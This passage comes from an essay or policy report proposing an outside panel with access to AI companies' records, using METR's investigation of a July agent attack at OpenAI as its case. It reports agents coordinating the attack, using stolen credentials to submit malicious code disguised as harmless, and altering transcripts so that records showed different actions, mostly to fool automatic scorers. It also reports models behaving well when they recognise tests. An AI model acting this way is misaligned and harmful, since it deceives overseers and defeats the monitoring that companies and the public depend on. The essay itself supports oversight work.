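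METR's investigation also offers a rough comparison, because its access grew over time. For the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third it received 1,196, covering almost every agent that had used the main message board. METR said it significantly expanded and revised its report because of the return visits. For example, it had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase of the agents' project, but learned on the third visit that it was usually the name of one agent, which had been assigning work to hundreds of others. Investigators who saw only the company's first selection might have missed how organised the agents were.

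More records are useful only to someone who can read them. Most of the 1,300 transcripts were longer than a million tokens, the word fragments in which AI models process text. Even at a million tokens each, a person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours per transcript and more than 35 years of full-time work for the whole set. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied free. The model it relied on, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack.

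METR reported that its AI analysts missed data, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the AI analysts were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A panel could reduce the risk by using models from a different company and checking a random sample by hand. It would need a budget for computing as well as for experts' time.

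### Evaluators who work inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator already inside would have had a large advantage over METR's team, which arrived more than two weeks after the attack.

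How much an embedded evaluator could do about the next incident would depend on the terms of the job. Evaluators who saw only the final tests before a release would have missed this incident. An evaluator would need to receive security alerts when staff do, cover internal models and training, and choose their own questions. METR's seven questions were reasonable, but nobody asked whether the company had ignored earlier warnings. Six of the seven resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the other, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

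Above all, embedded evaluators would need permission to warn someone outside the company without first getting its approval. They could warn a government panel, which would support them if the company objected. The panel would then not have to station its own members in every company, which part-time academics could never do. The arrangement would work badly if the company could dismiss an evaluator for warning the panel.

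### Objections to giving a panel this access

AI companies have valuable secrets, and a panel might leak them. METR's experience suggests that this risk is manageable. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked where it had done so. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. One of these concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. That information could well be a trade secret, but a panel would need it most to find out why the agents behaved as they did, so the panel should see it even if the public cannot. Panel members would need to have no stake in a rival company.

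Security is a harder problem, because every additional person with access to a powerful model is another target for thieves or foreign governments. But not every panel member would need the same level of access. Most of what a panel would have needed in June and July was in logs and transcripts, which its members could have read at the company's offices without holding a copy of the model. Only a few specialists would have to run or retrain a model. Some records also describe weaknesses in software that other organisations use, and a panel should keep those weaknesses confidential until the software's maker has fixed them. OpenAI reported one such weakness to the maker of its server software on 6 July.

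Companies could also gain influence over the investigators they let in. METR did not take payment for the investigation, but it depended on OpenAI's invitation, data and computing, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information in METR's report. METR disclosed that it had been conscious of the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. Another reader, replying to a complaint about the small team and narrow scope,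 noted that OpenAI had at least let the investigators come back twice when their access proved insufficient.

METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill because it had no right of access, and OpenAI might not have invited it back after a severe report. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, though the American nuclear safety board's experience shows that officials can obstruct access even when the law grants it. A legal right might also make companies more careful about what they write down, or slower to recognise something as an incident. Penalising companies for concealing incidents, but not for reporting them promptly, could limit these effects. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

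A panel would be too slow to stop an attack like the one in July, which is a job for the company's monitoring staff. More than 50 agents had joined in within a few hours of the first message on the main board, and the attack was over in about two days, before any committee could have met. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A panel could examine whether a company has such a rule, how often staff have used it, and what happened when they did not use it. The missed warnings of May and June developed over weeks, so there was time for this slower scrutiny.

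### Where the comparison with epidemics fails

A panel on AI would need some records that agents cannot reach, such as logs kept on a separate system, and would have to check the transcripts of the agents' work against them. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated from agents at OpenAI, an agent had made the record show a different action from the one it had taken. All the cases it found were small experiments, usually meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but METR acknowledged that it might have missed more skilful tampering. Epidemiologists can often correct for late or incomplete data, but they have much less experience of data falsified by the thing they are studying.

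The agents also responded to how they expected to be measured. People do this in an epidemic, for instance by avoiding a test that would keep them off work, but the virus does not. An AI model that behaves well when it recognises a test could pass every test a panel sets, which is another reason for the panel to want records of ordinary use.

Forecasting is also harder. In March 2020 a modeller who knew the number of infections and the doubling time could usefully forecast the next fortnight. There was no comparable rule for the agents, because their numbers on the message board rose partly when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and because a company's next model may have abilities that its last one lacked. A panel would do better to ask what an agent could reach if it got out than to extrapolate from the number of past incidents.

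In other respects a panel on AI would be better placed than Britain's modellers were. The British government had not measured most of what the modellers wanted to know. By 12 March 2020 it had confirmed 590 cases, between 0.5 and 3 per cent of infections on the earlier rough estimates. AI companies, by contrast, can record nearly everything their agents do. METR estimated that its transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. A legal right to the data would therefore be much more useful to an AI panel than it would have been to SPI-M-O.

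Acting early is also far less disruptive. In the invented example of the strict and lax policies, the strict one did so much harm itself that it was worth imposing only if the threat was at least 63 per cent likely to be serious. Suppose instead that pausing a test does 1 unit of harm and the attack it would prevent does 100. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent. Frequent false alarms would add to the harm, and the delays may seriously hurt a company racing its competitors. Still, a panel could reasonably recommend pausing a test on evidence that would be much too weak to justify a lockdown.

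On 25 July OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, a step with no equivalent for a health minister. A company can do this only while it controls every copy of a model, so a panel's warning will come too late if someone has already stolen the model or the company has published it for anyone to download.
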